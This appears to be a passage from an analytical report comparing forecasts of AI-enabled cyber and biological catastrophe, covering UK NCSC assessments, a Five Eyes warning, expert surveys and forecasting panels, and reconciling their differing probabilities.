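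The agency also changed its mind about where AI would help attackers most. In 2024 it expected AI to help most with deception, such as convincing fake emails. It foresaw "minimal uplift" for organised criminals in developing malicious software and exploits, and "no uplift" for novices in moving through a network after breaking in. By May 2025 it thought the most significant development would "highly likely" be AI that helps find and exploit flaws. The practitioners' answers a year later, and the test results since then, support the second view. According to the UK government, analysts should explain such changes under Britain's analytical standards, but the 2025 assessment mentions the earlier one without explaining why the agency's view changed.

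The NCSC's first assessment assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI and warned that one could change its forecast, so readers could treat the forecast as conditional. But the NCSC didn't say how much progress would count as a breakthrough, so it is hard to tell whether the assumption held.

The NCSC's second assessment was right that AI would improve the search for zero-days. It expected only highly capable states to exploit AI's full potential in the near term, but criminals appear to have used AI to develop a zero-day exploit by May 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising Anthropic's data, describes attackers with little skill working at the level of much more capable ones. The data covers only one company's users, but it is some evidence that the NCSC underestimated how much AI would help weaker attackers.

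The NCSC was more accurate in expecting attackers to mostly improve existing methods. According to CPO Magazine, the agency's 2025 review found that state-backed groups were using AI to automate parts of their campaigns without innovating much. Overall, the NCSC has predicted the direction of change better than the speed.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning titled *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They wrote that the most advanced models would exceed industry expectations and fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

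The agencies gave no probability and didn't define an event or a harm threshold, so almost any outcome would fit their warning. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra less than three months later supports the warning if it was about what models can do, but the evidence is mixed if it was about damage. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were fixing far more flaws by November, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them. Horne nevertheless spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. That phrase isn't on the official probability scale, so readers can't tell whether he meant 10% or 60%.

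The agencies' statement contains no prediction that advanced hacking capabilities will become broadly available to the public within the year, although CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected this. Most of the statement is advice to company boards that would be sensible even if AI stopped improving, such as installing security updates faster and replacing unsupported systems.

### Secret information and institutional interests

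The NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources. Classified intelligence should help most with questions about attackers that an outsider has little chance of answering, such as which states are trying to get into power networks and whether they use AI. It should help much less with predicting how fast AI will improve, which was the main weakness of the NCSC's earlier judgements. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* shows that when the British government warned business leaders in April 2026 that AI progress had sped up, it relied on the AI Security Institute's model tests, not on classified intelligence.

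The NCSC also doesn't reveal which of its judgements depend on secret evidence. A reader who disagrees with a judgement can't check whether the agency knows something important or has read the same test results and news reports as the reader. The practitioners' answers have a similar problem, because a former official may be relying on briefings that are years old.

Security agencies have reasons to sound alarmed, because the public is more likely to blame them for an attack they failed to foresee than for a false warning, and fear of attacks can help them get money. The NCSC called for urgent investment in security alongside its November warning, and the government announced a £90 million package for cyber defence at the agency's conference in April. Neither fact shows that the NCSC exaggerated. Its clearest error, on automated attacks, was to underestimate AI, whereas an agency that simply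 wanted to raise alarm would be expected to overestimate it. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* reports that the NCSC has also told security teams that advanced AI is a chance to get ahead of attackers.

These interests probably affect press releases and speeches more than formal assessments, where analysts have to choose a term from the scale. The May 2025 assessment is therefore better evidence than the Five Eyes statement of what the NCSC believed, even though part of the assessment is now out of date.

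Agreement between the agencies and the practitioners also adds less than it might seem to, because their concerns about AI that finds and exploits flaws may not be independent. About a fifth of the respondents with government experience had worked in the intelligence community, and the Five Eyes warning came out while the survey was open.

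## Why the estimates differ and what they say on a common scale

The 21% from the survey of 272 experts is about 260 times the 0.08% from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Some of that gap comes from the choice of figure, because the 0.08% assumes that AI progresses slowly. Without that assumption, the panel's experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% probability by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The 21% is 70 times as high as that. (An expert who considered only the slow and rapid scenarios would have to give rapid progress a probability of about 24% to arrive at 0.3%.)

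The institute now also collects such forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 0.47% chance of a similar catastrophe by the end of 2030. The institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July. That is weak support for forecasts of catastrophes, since a benchmark can only score questions that resolve fairly soon. The models may also have had access to the human forecasts.

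The table lists the main estimates. Its last column converts yearly probabilities to five years on the assumption that the risk stays constant.

| Source and event | Harm threshold | Period | Must AI be the cause? | Who answered | Answer | Over about five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues: weapons and cyberattacks | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or similar | 2025–2030 | Yes | At most 84 AI risk specialists | Mean: 21%, or 12% with mitigations | 21%, or 12% |
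| Forecasting Research Institute: major harm from AI | 50 deaths or $100 billion | To 2031 | Yes | AI experts | Median: 62% by 2050, with a quarter of that by 2031 | About 16% |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity | To 2030 | Yes | AI experts | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI catastrophe | At least 10% of humanity | To 2030 | Yes | Four AI models | Median: 0.47% | 0.47% |
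| Forecasting Research Institute: human-caused epidemic | Over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | No | 46 biology and biosecurity experts | Median: 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches top virologists | 1.5%, or 7.3% |
| Parry and colleagues: human-caused outbreak | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | 2028 | No | 77 forecasters and experts, 65 of them after the trial | Median: 0.3%, then 0.2% after the trial | 1.5%, then 1.0% |
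| *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*: epidemic started by a lone attacker | An epidemic, most likely with 100,000 to 10 million deaths | Any year | No | One author's model | 0.15%, or 1.0% with capable AI | 0.7%, or 4.9% |
| Halstead and Righetti: destructive computer worm | $10 billion | 2026 | No | 8 security experts | Median: about 12%, or 41% with capable AI | 47%, or 93% |

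### Converting the figures

If an event has a yearly probability *p*, the probability that it happens at least once in five years is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

Over five years, a yearly risk of 0.3% becomes 1.5%, and a yearly risk of 1.5% becomes 7.3%. Of that 7.3%, the experts already saw 1.5 percentage points of risk, and only the other 5.8 come from the AI capability they had to imagine.

The experts gave those answers for 2028 alone, so assuming the same risk every year is a strong assumption. If the yearly risk instead rose evenly from 0.3% in the first year to 1.5% in the fifth, the five-year total would be 4.4%. A constant risk is least plausible for worms, because a first $10 billion worm would lead many companies to fix the flaws it had exploited.

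The 16% is the product of two of the panel's medians, 0.62 × 0.25, on the conditional reading of its forecast for 2031.

### A catastrophe rated likelier than a smaller disaster

The survey's 21% is inconsistent with the panel's 16%. Any single event that meets the survey's threshold, by killing more than a million people or costing more than $100 billion, would also meet the panel's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion. The panel's question also includes accidents and software errors, while the survey's category covers only people using AI to attack. If both groups held the same beliefs, the survey's figure should be well below 16%.

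The survey did allow two routes to catastrophe that the panel's question lacks. One is intangible harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy, but this probably adds little to the survey's estimate. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies turn authoritarian by 2040. A worldwide collapse ten years earlier, caused by AI weapons or cyberattacks, should be far less likely.

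The other is adding up losses, which could matter much more, because anyone who counted many small crimes together could reasonably have answered close to 100%. The institute's forecasts by AI models avoid this problem because the cyberattack and epidemic questions are explicitly about cumulative harm.

### How much each difference can explain

**Threshold.** The panel's answers give some idea of how much the death threshold matters. The experts gave 16% for at least 50 deaths (or $100 billion) and 0.3% for about 800 million deaths, roughly 50 times lower. If the probability falls by the same factor each time the death toll rises tenfold, that factor is about 1.7, and the probability of more than a million deaths is about 1.5%. That estimate is more likely too high than too low, because some events at the bottom of the range, such as a plane crash, could never kill a million people. On deaths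 alone, the higher threshold explains about a fivefold difference between the survey and the panel's 0.3%.

Money complicates this. The studies set very different exchange rates between deaths and dollars:

| Study | Alternative thresholds | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 272 experts | 1 million deaths or $100 billion | $100,000 |
| AI models' forecasts | 100,000 deaths or $220 billion | $2.2 million |
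| Outbreak forecast with the laboratory trial | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion | $10 million |
| Panel's major harm event | 50 deaths or $100 billion | $2 billion |

An attacker could reach the survey's threshold much more easily through financial damage than through deaths, while the panel's threshold is much easier to reach through deaths. If many survey respondents had in mind a $100 billion cyberattack that killed no one, which would not come close to counting in the panel's forecast of mass death, the thresholds explain far more than a factor of five in the difference between the estimates.

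If the survey's answers followed a beta distribution, a common curve for quantities between 0% and 100%, their median would be between 5% and 9%, compared with a mean of 21%. This calculation uses the standard deviation of 26 to 29 points that the published interval implies. It is rough because the real answers probably clustered at round numbers.

The choice between mean and median also matters when estimates are low. In the outbreak survey of 77 people, a single answer of 50% would have added 0.65 percentage points to the mean, more than twice the median of 0.3%.

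The response format, which asked respondents to divide 100 points among five levels, could account for anywhere from none to almost half of the 21%. In the worm survey, changing the form of the question changed the same experts' expected damage by a factor of about six.

**Panel.** Specialists gave higher answers than superforecasters on some questions but not all. The two groups roughly agreed about epidemics with 100,000 deaths, and superforecasters gave the higher probability for an AI event with 50 deaths. The security experts' answers on worms were about two and a half times the superforecasters'. In the 2022 tournament, the groups differed nearly fourfold on a catastrophe from engineered pathogens and sixfold on human extinction by 2100. The difference seems to grow with the severity of the event, which would make it moderate at a million deaths. But the survey recruited people who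 work on AI risk, and they may be more worried than the AI experts on the panel.

Specialists have given high estimates before. In the 2005 Lugar survey, cited in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, they put the probability of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs loaded with chlorine in 2007, but no CBRN attack in those five years caused deaths on a catastrophic scale. Whether the specialists were right depends almost entirely on how large an attack has to be to count.

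**Breadth.** The panel's questions cover every way AI could cause harm, so breadth can't explain why the survey's figure is higher than the panel's. But it helps explain why the 21% is higher than the epidemic forecasts. Even if AI gave novices the practical help of a virologist, the epidemic experts' answers imply an increase of only 5.8 percentage points in the five-year probability of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Not all such epidemics would reach the survey's threshold of one million deaths. Luca Righetti's 90% range for deaths in an epidemic started by a lone attacker is 100,000 to 10 million. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is one million, so perhaps half of such epidemics would pass the threshold.

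That leaves about 3 of the 21 points for pathogens. The other 18 would have to come from cyberattacks, drones and other weapons, or from AI specialists being more worried about biology than biologists are.

The dates of the survey and the panel make the gap between their estimates harder to explain. The survey ended in November 2025, before AI's large gains in hacking ability in 2026. The panel answered in May and June 2026, after the first of those gains. If the gains had raised estimates generally, the panel's estimates should have been higher than the survey's, but they were lower.

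Both groups may still have expected too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Correcting for this would raise the low estimates, but not enough to close the gap. An expert whose answers matched the panel's medians would move only from about 0.3% to about 1%, even after becoming certain that progress would be rapid.

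Adjusting only for the different thresholds and averaging methods removes most of the 70-fold gap. It leaves a survey median of perhaps 5% to 9% against about 1.5% on the panel, a difference of three to six times. The remaining differences in format and panel, and the possibility of a purely financial catastrophe, could easily account for the rest. The headline figures therefore don't show whether the two groups disagree about the risk.

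### Where people do disagree

The clearest disagreements are between people who answered the same question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all specialists, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Definitions, dates and averaging can't explain this more than 160-fold difference, because the two groups worked on the question together. Long discussion did little to reduce it.

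Those 22 were not typical, but the 77 people in the outbreak survey were also widely divided. A controlled experiment seems to have narrowed their differences where argument had not. However, their question was also about a much nearer date, and some of the convergence may have been conformity.

Estimates from AI systems also differ. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a fivefold range in their probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2050, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

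Some disagreements are substantive, such as whether smaller disasters would first frighten governments into acting. Others are about what counts as a risk from AI. The expert panel's median member attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Others thought that the main routes without AI remain dangerous on their own. An epidemic from a laboratory that uses AI for routine work might count as AI-related on the first view but not on the second, so two people could expect the same number of deaths and still give very different answers.

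### Why better models move the estimates so little

Forecasts change much more when forecasters imagine AI progress than they have after actual progress. The median forecast probability of a major outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3% in late 2025, after a model had matched the best team of virologists on a written test.

One reason is that forecasters may already have allowed for the progress. Suppose someone puts the yearly risk at 1% if AI passes a certain test and 0.2% if it doesn't. If they give AI an 80% chance of passing, their overall estimate is 0.84%, which rises only to 1% when it passes. If they had given it a 20% chance, their estimate would rise from 0.36% to 1%, almost three times as high. The AI models' forecasts resemble the first case. Assuming faster-than-expected AI progress over six months (the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast) raised the model's probability of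 catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of only 1.42.

This can't be the whole explanation for biology, where the test result came years earlier than most of the epidemic experts had expected. For a capable model to lead to a catastrophe, someone must also be able to get the model, want to cause mass harm, carry out the whole plan and get past the defences.

Companies limit access by withholding their strongest models or blocking dangerous requests. This mostly delays attackers, because open models have been less than a year behind the best closed ones. In biology, an attacker also needs materials and a laboratory, which a downloaded model can't provide.

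*Intent.* Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that biological attacks are extremely rare, even though nearly 10,000 people a year earn doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences in the United States alone. A lack of skill therefore can't be the only thing holding people back.

Righetti's model of lone attackers assumes that 0.3 in a million biologists with laboratory doctorates would try to make a virus in a given year, compared with 0.03 in a million science and engineering graduates. He also assumes that one attempt in five starts an epidemic, so his totals imply about one serious attempt every 130 years without capable AI and one every 20 years with it. Part of that increase comes from his assumption that AI makes graduates twice as likely to try. There is very little evidence for any of these rates of attempt, and raising them all tenfold would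 raise the estimated risk tenfold.

More people may also want to carry out attacks as attacks become easier, as the history of computer worms suggests. Today's lack of attempts is therefore weaker evidence that few people would try if making a biological virus were easy.

*Execution.* Forecasters of the laboratory trial thought that success at its tasks was closely related to the ability to make an influenza virus. Parry and colleagues report that, after seeing the disappointing result, these forecasters lowered their forecasts of whether novices could make the virus by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak. The two changes are consistent because an outbreak doesn't have to start with a novice.

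Defenders can stop an attack after it has started, for example by isolating patients in a hospital or disconnecting a company's stolen account. Forecasts of catastrophe have to allow for such responses, which are hard to test in advance. The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues named speed of response as the most important gap in defending against AI threats.

### Cyberattacks and biology

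In cybersecurity, there is now evidence about most of these steps. Models have taken over a simulated company network, and one hacker's AI agents have broken into about 100 real companies. Such attackers exist and can get suitable models, so the main uncertainties are how well defenders will respond and how much damage each break-in will do.

In biology, AI models have improved mainly in their test scores. The controlled laboratory trial detected no uplift for novices from mid-2025 models, and there is no public record of anyone starting an epidemic with AI's help.

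A failed attempt also sets a hacker back much less than a biological attacker. The hacker got into roughly 8% of the more than 1,200 websites attacked and lost almost nothing on the rest. A biological attacker with the same 8% chance might spend months on a single attempt. Hackers can try many targets, so a modest success rate still produces many break-ins, and better hacking models should therefore raise total losses fairly quickly. But they should raise the probability of a single $100 billion event much less, because most break-ins do limited damage.

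A single successful biological attack might pass a threshold of 100,000 deaths. Good evidence that AI enables people to complete the practical work would therefore bear directly on the probability of catastrophe.
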